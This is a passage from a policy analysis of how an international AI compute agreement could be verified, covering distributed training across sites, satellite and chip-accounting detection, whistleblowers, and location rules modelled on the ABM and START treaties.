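In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers it consists of), and pool their results before starting the next batch. In data parallelism, the simplest way to share this work, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then exchange gradients, which are the adjustments each group has calculated. Other methods divide the model among the chips, and some need so much communication that they are practical only over short, fast connections.

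Exchanging gradients over an ordinary internet connection takes far longer than the computing. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years if the participants exchanged full gradients at a typical home upload speed.

Private fiber-optic links relax this constraint. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 American sites, which nobody has attempted. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and a signal would cross the 4,800 km network in about 24 milliseconds, so distance alone would hardly slow the run. Capacity is harder to provide, because neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.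 Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would delay training by no more than five days in a hundred.

Sites can also communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts the traffic by a similar factor. The model is somewhat worse for the same amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend holds, a reference cluster split among 13 sites would need about 1.65 times as much computation to produce an equally good model. A run that takes five months at one site would take about eight, which would give the verifier three more months to find it.

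### Training runs across separate sites

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in a single building. Since Llama 4, it has run training jobs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, as Li, Golden and colleagues describe in *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026). Delays between the buildings are typical of a distance of about ten kilometers, and the links between them have roughly a third to an eighth of the capacity of the network inside a building. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic travels between buildings, because Meta uses data parallelism across them and keeps the most demanding exchanges within part of one building. Li and colleagues report that the chips stay well used. They now want to train across regions more than 200 km apart, because no single location can supply enough power.

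Other companies have done something similar, though with fewer published details. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to *Multicluster training*, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings.

The tests over long distances are much smaller. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 km apart. AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports that the test kept more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site and used about 3,072 chips. That is about 3 percent of the number in a reference cluster of H100s.

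Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo in which a failure at one site does not stop the others. The company used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to 4o4 AI's *Decoupled DiLoCo*. For eight data centers, the method needs 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional data parallelism, according to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*. But a 12-billion-parameter model is small today, and the larger test, of how the system handles hardware failures with 1.2 million chips, was a simulation.

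Splitting training among sites can also produce a worse model, in addition to slowing the work. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers. Communication added only 6 percent to the work, but the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

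Reinforcement learning is easier to split among sites. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the model toward the better ones. A distant site can generate answers as long as it regularly receives an updated copy of the model. In *TensorHub* (2026), a training step took 68 seconds, and each chip in a second data center at first waited 7.8 seconds for its update. A better way of passing copies along cut the wait to 2.5 seconds for two chips and less than half a second for the rest. According to Epoch AI, generating answers used four times as much compute as adjusting the model in one public run. Splitting the work this way makes verification harder, because a site that generates answers for training does much the same work as one that answers users. An agreement would have to specify whether generating answers for training counts toward the limit.

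### Linked campuses and scattered small sites

Splitting a run between two giant campuses poses a very different problem for the verifier from scattering it over many small buildings.

*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes how the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers. Microsoft has already linked its giant Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta over a dedicated network. The two sites are about 700 miles apart, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Activates Fairwater AI Superfactory*. A Microsoft manager quoted in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* calls this "a network of sites supporting that one job." OpenAI trains frontier models on the Fairwater supercomputers, but this does not show that any single run has used both sites.

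Satellites can find linked campuses as easily as separate ones, but it is harder to decide which campuses' capacity to add together. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta alone has 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the reference cluster. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, SemiAnalysis expected Google's Omaha site and three other campuses, the farthest about 50 miles away, to form one gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. An accurate estimate for Omaha alone would therefore understate the capacity available to a single training run. If the campuses are declared, inspectors can examine the links between them. Detailed power meters might also help identify sites that are training together, because sites that exchange gradients at every step should pause at the same time.

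Networks of volunteers and small companies also train models over the internet. In late 2025 their largest runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the largest commercial runs. The biggest active network that Epoch AI found was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed it would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about two weeks and the 10²⁵ limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in about four months, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 35 years. Such networks are therefore already a problem for the strictest proposals but not yet for the loosest. Their runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest commercial ones, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

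A state that broke an agreement would probably use its own chips at a moderate number of sites. Companies prefer big campuses because they are simpler to run, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a ban on large runs would give violators a reason to spread out. They think verifiers may have to monitor data centers with as few as about 5,000 chips. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that split training loses little efficiency, which would mean that small data centers need checking too.

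Splitting a cluster also gives the developer more choice of location. If the reference cluster is divided among 13 sites, each needs only about 13 MW instead of 170 MW, and many ordinary towns can supply 13 MW. The developer no longer has to build near a gas field, at a dam or on an empty plain, so the verifier loses its best clue about where to look.

### The chance of finding one site in thirteen

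Splitting a cluster makes each site harder to find, but it also gives the verifier more sites to find. If the verifier has the same chance *p* of finding each of *n* sites, and the outcomes are independent, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the reference cluster's 130 MW of IT power is divided among 13 sites of 10 MW each, about the size at which satellite searches begin to miss data centers. The detection chances below are illustrative.

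| Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 3.9 |
| 16% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 12% | 0.13 |

If the verifier had a 90 percent chance of finding the undivided cluster, splitting the cluster helps the verifier as long as each small site has more than about a 16 percent chance of discovery. That is plausible on empty ground, where even a 10 MW building stands out, but much less so in an industrial belt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Dividing the cluster further would therefore also give the verifier many more legitimate facilities to rule out.

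The formula overstates the verifier's chances if the sites resemble each other. An operator is likely to use one building design and one set of contractors, so analysts who fail to recognize the first building may fail to recognize any of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the design is recognizable, and that the verifier finds each site with a probability of 55 percent if it is and 5 percent if it is not. The average probability of finding each site is still 30 percent, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 99 to 74 percent.

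If the sites are similar, a verifier that has found one can look for others with the same roof, suppliers and network connections. Epoch AI's researchers matched one Amazon building to another in much the same way.

Whether finding a single site proves a violation depends on the agreement. One of the 13 sites would hold about 7,700 H100-equivalents, far more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, so finding it would prove a violation under their limit. If an agreement limited only the FLOP in a training run, the verifier would have to show that the site was working on the same model as other sites, which it might not have found.

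### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting starts with the number of chips manufacturers produce, which can be counted regardless of where the chips go or how many are kept at each site. The verifier compares this number with the number of chips it can trace to known owners and sites, then investigates the difference.

Public data already allow a rough accounting of chips by owner rather than location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them, but at that point had located facilities holding only 15 percent. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million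 unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A million chips would be enough for about ten reference clusters if each chip were as powerful as an H100, so the bound is still too loose to rule out even one cluster. To rule one out, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips. To rule out a set of about 200 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, the verifier would have to account for 99.999 percent.

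The bound also assumes that chips with a known owner are not in a hidden cluster, but a company can own chips openly and keep some of them at an undeclared site. Verifiers therefore have to match ownership records with serial numbers that inspectors have read at declared sites. This check again depends on location, because inspectors may have trouble getting into those sites.

Chips that have not been made yet should be easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and as a last resort governments could stop production. If this worked, no new chips could reach undeclared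 sites, so the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

This is partly why they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does as thresholds fall. A lower threshold makes tracking more expensive but does not defeat it. It also makes secret chip factories more feasible in the long run, but a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

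The argument is persuasive for new chips, but stealing or diverting chips in transit gets easier as fewer are needed, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. They also leave out consumer graphics cards, which millions of people own and nobody could track in the same way.

### Chip location checks

A chip could also provide evidence of roughly where it is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip is probably within 200 km of the server. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could not be more than 300 km away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to show which chip sent it.

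This check reveals only a general location, which may make it easier for states to accept but also makes it work better in some places than others. Servers are common near cities, but in placement A the nearest might be 1,000 km away, which would leave a very large area where the chip could be. In placement D, a result accurate to 200 km would not show which side of the border the chip was on. The check also cannot distinguish a declared data center from an undeclared one in the next town.

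The method's main weakness is that someone could extract a chip's key and use another device to respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips would first need better protection against tampering. Chips already in use may also lack the necessary functions. But if a chip failed to respond when it should, the verifier would at least have a serial number to ask about.

Scher and Thiergart find another hardware measure especially promising for declared sites. Inspectors would limit the connections leaving each small group of perhaps 128 chips, so that the group could send text to users but could not exchange gradients with other groups. This would prevent a declared site from contributing to a split training run, wherever the other sites were. DeepMind's results make the limit harder to design, because DeepMind's method needs less than a hundredth of the usual traffic.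 A limit that stopped conventional data parallelism might let that traffic through, and a much tighter limit might interfere with ordinary service.

### Whistleblowers

People can reveal what satellites miss, as they did at Al Kibar and Fordow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most of the technical methods. It describes their effectiveness as less certain, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

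If each of 300 people who knew about a violation had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 78 percent. With 30 people, it would be 14 percent. If the 300 were more loyal or more afraid, and each had only a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 26 percent. These figures are guesses, but they show that loyalty can matter as much as the number of people who know.

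A remote site could change both who knows about a cluster and how safely they can report it. The operator has to bring in builders and technicians from elsewhere, and many of them will eventually leave, taking what they know with them. But workers who live in company housing, far from journalists and lawyers, depend heavily on their employer and may find it hard to report anything safely. On a military base, secrecy laws could make reporting a serious crime. An industrial belt has more passers-by, but few of them would have reason to wonder about another large building.

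Splitting the cluster also has mixed effects. Smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, but thirteen sites may well need more staff in total than one. Many of those workers would not realize they had anything to report, because a technician who maintains servers at a 10 MW data center may not know that twelve other sites are training the same model. The engineers who run the training are the most likely to know, and they can work far from any of the sites.

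### When methods fail together

Combining methods can help the verifier a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose satellites miss an undeclared cluster 20 percent of the time and electricity records miss it 5 percent of the time. The chance that both methods miss it is then:

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

If the cluster is at a site with its own power generation and leaves no utility record, the second method always fails, and the chance of missing the cluster returns to 0.2. This may soon be common. According to Epoch AI, at least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the United States will use on-site gas plants.

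Failures can also be linked when both methods still work. In general, the second number in the multiplication should be the chance that electricity records miss the cluster given that satellites have missed it. If the records fail only in places where satellites also fail, the chance that both miss is 5 percent instead of 1 percent. The table adds chip accounting as a third method and assumes that it misses the cluster 30 percent of the time, independently of the other two.

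| Situation | Satellites miss | Electricity records miss | Both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Records fail only where satellites do | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| No utility record | 20% | 100% | 20% | 6% |
| No utility record, and nearby power plants confuse the images | 40% | 100% | 40% | 12% |

The last row describes a bad version of placement B, in which one decision about where to build weakens two methods. This outcome isn't inevitable, because a gas plant's pipeline and exhaust may help satellite monitoring more than the clutter hurts it. In placement D, the military base could weaken even more methods, because secrecy there affects images, electricity records, inspections and whistleblowers.

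These differences affect what the verifier can conclude when it finds nothing. If it initially put the probability of an undeclared cluster at 10 percent, finding nothing with two independent methods would lower that to about 0.1 percent. Without the utility record, finding nothing would lower it only to about 2 percent.

Baker and colleagues propose a system that relies much less on location. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers. They expect that the first three layers could still be circumvented until researchers solve a long list of technical problems, so in the near term the verifier would depend mostly on people.

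Chip accounting is the method least affected by a cluster's surroundings, but it may still fail at the same time as the other methods if one government controls all the records. When chips come from a foreign supplier, the verifier can check sales against records that the inspected state does not hold. The chips at Horinger come from Huawei, a Chinese company, so in a dispute over a similar site, the sales records, the electricity records and permission to enter could all depend on the Chinese government.

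## Location rules that an agreement could contain

Developers and governments decide where to put clusters, and a compute agreement could restrict their choice. Seven kinds of location rule would most affect the verifier's work.

| Rule | What becomes easier to check | Main cost | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare coordinates | Whether a cluster found by satellite is a declared one | Gives an enemy a list of targets | Armed forces |
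| Gather chips into a few monitored sites | Chip counts, and how the chips are used | Moving small clusters | Universities, small companies |
| Build only in permitted zones | Whether a large cluster is legal at all | Less choice of land and power | Developers, regions left out |
| Keep a distance from military facilities | Anything that requires a visit | Gives up some guarded, well-supplied land | Agencies that host data centers |
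| Do not interfere with satellites | Cooling capacity, construction progress | Less freedom in building design | Operators who put equipment indoors |
| Give notice before construction | Unexplained building sites | Reveals plans early | Developers still buying land |
| Meter every power connection | The most computing a site can have done | Reveals how busy the site is | Operators, armies |

Existing proposals use only some of these rules. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, five include some monitoring of power use, and only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, would gather chips into monitored facilities. Arms control agreements have used location rules for longer, and the most instructive case involves a Soviet radar.

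### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Its negotiators paid special attention to large radars, which took longer to build than any other part of a missile defense. A radar that warns of an attack may also be able to guide interceptors, so the negotiators used location to separate the two roles. Neither country could build new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", according to the text quoted in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo from Nitze and Timbie to the US secretary of state. A radar on the edge of a country can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to direct the defense of the interior.

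In July 1983 American analysts spotted a radar under construction at Abalakovo, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) reported that it was about 760 km from the nearest border. It faced northeast across Siberia, where it would fill a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. One of its two main buildings was 95 meters long and would be 86 meters high. The analysts compared it with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier.

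The Soviet government said that the radar would track objects in space. The treaty allowed such radars anywhere and applied its location rule only to early-warning radars, so whether this one was a violation depended on its purpose. The evidence was against the Soviet explanation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that the radar's orientation was ideal for early warning but not very useful for following satellites. Its antennas also leaned at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while an older Soviet type that tracked satellites combined antennas at four different angles. In February 1985 the US government declared the radar a violation because of its "siting, orientation and capability", according to a report published by the Reagan Library (1985).

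In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. In public, Moscow tried to settle the dispute without dismantling the radar. It let members of the US Congress visit in September 1987, but Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, reported that what they saw did not change the American assessment. In October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction, which the Americans could not confirm because the remaining work was indoors. According to the U.S. State Department, a Soviet official later suggested informally that the two countries run the radar together. Washington insisted that it be dismantled.

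In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the station was an early-warning radar and that Moscow would dismantle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported that he told the Soviet parliament the next month that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the pact.

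Without the location rule, Moscow could have truthfully said from the start that the radar was for early warning, which was a legal purpose. The Americans would then have had to prove that it was really meant for missile defense. Because the rule banned early-warning radars at that spot, Moscow had to offer a different explanation, which outsiders could test against visible features such as the direction and tilt of the antennas.

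Under a zone rule for clusters, a verifier would only have to show that a building outside the zones was a large AI cluster. It would not have to show that the cluster was training a forbidden model, which images and meters cannot establish. The rule would work better if it covered every large computing site, whatever its purpose, because the ABM Treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars prolonged the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years.

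The case is less encouraging about how quickly a breach can be found and admitted. The Americans found a very tall building more than two years after work on it began, and the Soviet government took another six years to admit the breach. The first building at Horinger took twenty months to build, so a verifier as slow as the Americans were in 1983 would find a cluster like it already running. Satellites now photograph the ground far more often, but better images would not shorten the dispute that follows a discovery.

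Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on the account of two former Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov, explains why Moscow built its radar inland. A permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. The Soviet leadership chose Krasnoyarsk mainly because it was cheaper, and did not foresee the political trouble. States will be tempted to break a location rule if the permitted places cost much more than the forbidden ones, even if they have nothing else to gain.

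A data center would need a different remedy. Nitze and Timbie wanted the Soviet Union to destroy the radar's antennas and the buildings that held them, since these took longest to build, but they were willing to leave the power supply. At a data center, the chips are the easiest part to replace, while the power supply and cooling take much longer to build. An operator that removed only the chips could restore the cluster within weeks if it could get new ones.

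### Mobile missiles and forces near borders

START I also covered missiles on trucks, which, unlike a radar, can move. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* required each country to base its road-mobile missile launchers in "restricted areas" of at most 5 square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. The sheds in a restricted area could not have room for more launchers than the country had declared there. Larger "deployment areas" of up to 125,000 square kilometers, a little smaller than Greece, surrounded the restricted areas. Launchers could leave the restricted areas for routine movements, relocations or dispersals, but could leave the deployment areas only for relocations or for dispersals in a crisis. A relocation could take no more than 25 days.

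These limits made satellite monitoring manageable, because analysts could check a known set of sheds but could not watch all of Siberia for trucks. A launcher in the wrong place was evidence of a violation, whatever its purpose. To find an undeclared launcher, the verifier still had to search everywhere else, as it would for an undeclared cluster.

A location rule can fail even when everyone can see the breach, as happened with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The treaty, signed in 1990, capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. It set lower limits for the northern and southern flanks so that neither side could move forces out of central Europe and mass them there. When the Soviet Union broke up a year later, Russia inherited limits that allowed it 1,300 tanks in the whole flank area, which included its own territory around St. Petersburg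 and in the North Caucasus.

In December 1994 Russia went to war in Chechnya, inside the southern flank, and it missed the November 1995 deadline for meeting the limits. In 1996 the other parties agreed to relax the limits by shrinking the flank zone and letting Russia keep 1,800 tanks in the original area from 1999. A revised treaty followed in 1999, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs.

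The flank limits were only one cause of the treaty's collapse, and the dispute over Georgia and Moldova probably mattered more by the end. But they were the first part of the treaty to fail, because they restricted Russia most tightly where it most wanted troops. Inspections and data exchanges had worked well enough that everyone knew Russia was exceeding the limits.

Zones for data centers could quickly go out of date, as the Emirati plan for one giant campus did after the Iranian attacks. An agreement would need a way to redraw its zones, perhaps at a review every few years, so that a government with a new reason to build elsewhere could request a change before building. There is less reason to copy a limit on building near borders, because satellite images work as well there as elsewhere and the limit would cover harmless sites such as the data center in Johor Bahru.

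### Turning the precedents into rules for clusters

START I's counting rules avoided many arguments about purpose by treating certain canisters and silos as holding missiles. A canister that left the factory with a missile inside counted as containing one until its owner launched or removed the missile. A new silo counted as holding a missile once builders had finished digging and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first.

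A compute agreement could presume that any data hall with enough power and cooling is full of AI chips, unless the owner admits inspectors and shows otherwise. The rule would burden some innocent operators, such as bitcoin miners, but a short inspection could clear them because mining computers look nothing like AI servers. Operators of a secretive government data center would find it harder to clear themselves.

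Permitted zones would let the verifier watch the legal sites cheaply. Suppose an agreement allowed fifty zones of 5 square kilometers each, the size of START's restricted areas. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price for sharp images, photographing all fifty every week would cost about $200,000 a year. At $300 per square kilometer, it would cost about $4 million, much less than a single set of sharp images of Inner Mongolia. China might accept zones more readily than the United States would, because its government already steers data centers toward chosen regions. American developers buy land wherever they can get power, and state governments compete for their investment.

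Placing zones away from military sites could also spare inspectors disputes over sensitive neighboring facilities. A separation rule would exclude little land. If a country the size of China had 1,000 military sites and the rule barred clusters within 5 km of each, it would exclude at most 80,000 square kilometers, or 0.8 percent of the territory. The rule would also have to stop armies from building new bases next to existing clusters.

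Governments that want AI data centers near nuclear weapons work would object to a rule separating the two. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers. Two of them, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, also host nuclear weapons work. Such sites have spare land, strong power connections and guards, and a separation rule would stop the government from using these for AI data centers.

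START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and from using concealment that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not apply to missile bases or to shelters against the weather, so the treaty let each side ask the other, up to seven times a year, to open the roofs of chosen launcher sheds and leave the launchers in view. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request.

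The operator of a data center could shut down a chosen hall for a few hours while a thermal satellite passed over. The verifier could see which cooling units belonged to that hall, and whether a hall declared empty was warm. By Thomas's estimate of AI data center revenue, shutting down the whole reference cluster for six hours would lose the operator about $1 million in revenue. The operator would also have to stop any training run in progress.

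A ban on concealment would be harder to write for data centers than for missiles, because many ordinary data center designs, such as Amazon's standard building, keep equipment out of sight. Banning these designs would be expensive and would look like an attack on particular companies. The agreement could instead require the operator of any site with hidden equipment to supply the site's plans and accept a meter.

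An agreement could require developers to report every large data center before clearing the ground. Satellites can detect a construction site before its purpose is clear, and under this rule an unexplained site would be a reason for an inspection well before any chips arrived. Planned power use should also trigger the requirement, because a developer who converts an existing factory clears no land. Developers would object that reporting their plans alerts competitors and raises the price of land they have not yet bought. Letting them report confidentially to an international body would address most of this objection, though some companies would worry about leaks.

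The location rules should cover power meters because a site's layout determines how easily the verifier can monitor its power. START limited each base for rail-mobile missiles to two entrances, which reduced the number of places that analysts had to watch. An agreement could similarly limit the number of power connections at each site and require a meter on each one, including those from on-site generators. The limit should allow for spare connections, since operators like to have backup supplies. The meters would cost very little compared with the chips, but there would be serious resistance to sharing detailed readings.

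### The consolidation clause

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further than any of these precedents. It requires any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the draft's threshold for monitoring and two years to reach its threshold for a ban.

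Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its clusters, move them where necessary and hand over a register. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

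The clause has few rules about where facilities should be. States may not keep chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and they would have to consolidate further on request. They should also avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Inspectors driving at 60 km an hour could cover 720 km in that time, so sites in most deserts would qualify. A cluster in placement A would miss the 12-hour limit only if it was unusually far from an airport and had no airstrip.

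Large data centers could keep their current locations and owners. According to an appendix, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could become monitored facilities if they can be made secure, while clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger ones. Their owners could keep using the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could buy chips outright or offer incentives such as cheap electricity. In the United States, the Constitution would require compensation for anything the government seized.

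The appendix also sets out a slower timetable than the clause itself:

| Time after entry into force | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

The clause gives states 120 days to consolidate even the smallest clusters it covers, while the appendix gives them two years. The longer period is more realistic because small clusters are scattered among universities and companies, and satellites cannot find them. Scher and colleagues recognize that a staged process gives states more opportunities to hide chips. But starting with the largest sites still makes sense, because most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few places and large clusters can exceed a training limit fastest.

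They regard consolidation as necessary for now because current chips cannot report their own use securely. If researchers develop reliable controls inside the chips, which might take two to five years, a verifier might be able to monitor chips anywhere, and some location rules could then lapse.

### Concentrated sites as targets

Armed forces would object to an agreement that concentrates a country's computing at a few declared sites, because an enemy would know where to strike. If a state divided its large clusters equally among five sites, a successful attack on one would destroy 20 percent of its capacity. With fifty sites, it would lose 2 percent, but inspectors would have ten times as many sites to monitor.

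Some people want data centers to stay vulnerable to attack because this could deter a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state in such a race threatens every other state, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Its rivals can disable the project by hacking, sabotage or, as a last resort, missiles. If every government knows this, none should expect to win, so each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

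Nuclear powers deliberately put missile silos far from large cities, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same principle of "city avoidance" would "advise placing large AI datacenters in remote areas". The purpose is to protect civilians if someone attacks, and they do not claim that remote sites are easier to verify. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses. They estimate that burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and would raise the cost of a whole project to several hundred billion dollars.

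Scher and colleagues also count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. But they deliberately leave out a rule on distance from cities. Many data centers are already near cities, and they think a violator's site could probably be shut down without much harm to the surroundings. In their appendix, they acknowledge that some sites might eventually move away from populated areas.

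City avoidance would protect people who live near data centers, but it may also make a rival more willing to attack, because an attack that kills few civilians carries less political risk. Hendrycks and colleagues do not resolve this problem. The threat of attack also restrains a government only if it believes that its data centers are safe as long as it complies. Iran's strikes on commercial data centers in the Gulf give governments reason to doubt this. A government that fears attack whatever it does will want to spread its chips out or bury them, and either would make verification harder.

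Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would help those states avoid sabotaging data centers that only serve consumers. But they dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development as unenforceable without verification, so they see transparency as a support for deterrence rather than a replacement for it. A compute agreement would need verification that governments trust enough to leave their clusters in the open.

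Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. The switches would work wherever the clusters were and would harm no bystanders. But few armies would accept a device that lets a rival turn off their country's largest computers, and the switches would be an obvious target for hackers.

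### Sealed and delayed declarations

START dealt with the fear of targeting by keeping declarations confidential. The two countries gave each other coordinates and site diagrams, but neither could publish them without the other's consent. Confidentiality protects a site from third parties, such as Iran in the case of Gulf sites, but not from the rival that receives the list.

A state could instead delay its declarations. A mobile missile's week-old position is nearly useless to an attacker, but a data center stays in the same place, so a delay protects it only until the state declares it. A long delay would also defeat the purpose of a training limit. If a state could wait six months before declaring a new site, the reference cluster could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the meantime.

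Encryption is more promising. The state would write a record for each site, with its coordinates and chip count, and add a long random number. It would then run each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code:

code = hash(site record + random number)

The state gives the verifier only the codes. Nobody can work backwards from a code to the record, and the state cannot later change a record without changing its code. Without the random number, a computer could try every possible location in seconds, because a country the size of China contains only about a billion 100-meter squares.

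When a satellite finds a suspicious building, the verifier asks the state to open the record for that location. The site is declared if the record matches its code, and undeclared if the state has no such record. The state reveals little by answering, because the verifier has already found the building. The verifier could also open some records at random to check their accuracy. If 10 records out of 100 were false, opening 20 would expose at least one of them 90 percent of the time.

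Sealed records would make other checks harder. A verifier that does not know where the declared sites are cannot subtract their electricity use from a region's total to find undeclared use, although the state could publish the sites' metered totals by region. Inspectors cannot make routine visits to a site whose record is still sealed. Sealing also protects large clusters least, since satellites can probably find them anyway. It would be most useful for hiding the location of medium-sized sites and the layout of large ones, such as which building holds the power equipment.

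### Delay, grid limits and existing sites

Companies would worry more about delay than about missiles. By Thomas's figures, each month of delay to the reference cluster would cost its owner more than $100 million in lost revenue. Requiring developers to give notice need not cause any delay if the notice period runs while they wait for permits and equipment. But a long delay could result if they had to obtain approval, especially if a rival government had a vote.

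Power is a harder constraint on concentration. Ten campuses holding all the computing equipment at the sites Epoch AI tracks would need about 2 GW each, roughly what Amazon plans in Indiana. That is possible, but few places have that much power to spare, and at many sites the operator would have to build its own plant. Requiring grid power to get better records could delay a project for years. It makes more sense to allow on-site generation and meter it.

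No government would tear down its largest data centers to join an agreement, so any location rule would need an exemption for existing sites. The ABM Treaty had one, since its rule covered only radars that a country deployed "in the future". But the exemption led to a dispute after the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet paper *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* shows that Moscow pointed in response to a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland, outside US territory. The Americans replied that they were modernizing a station that predated the treaty.

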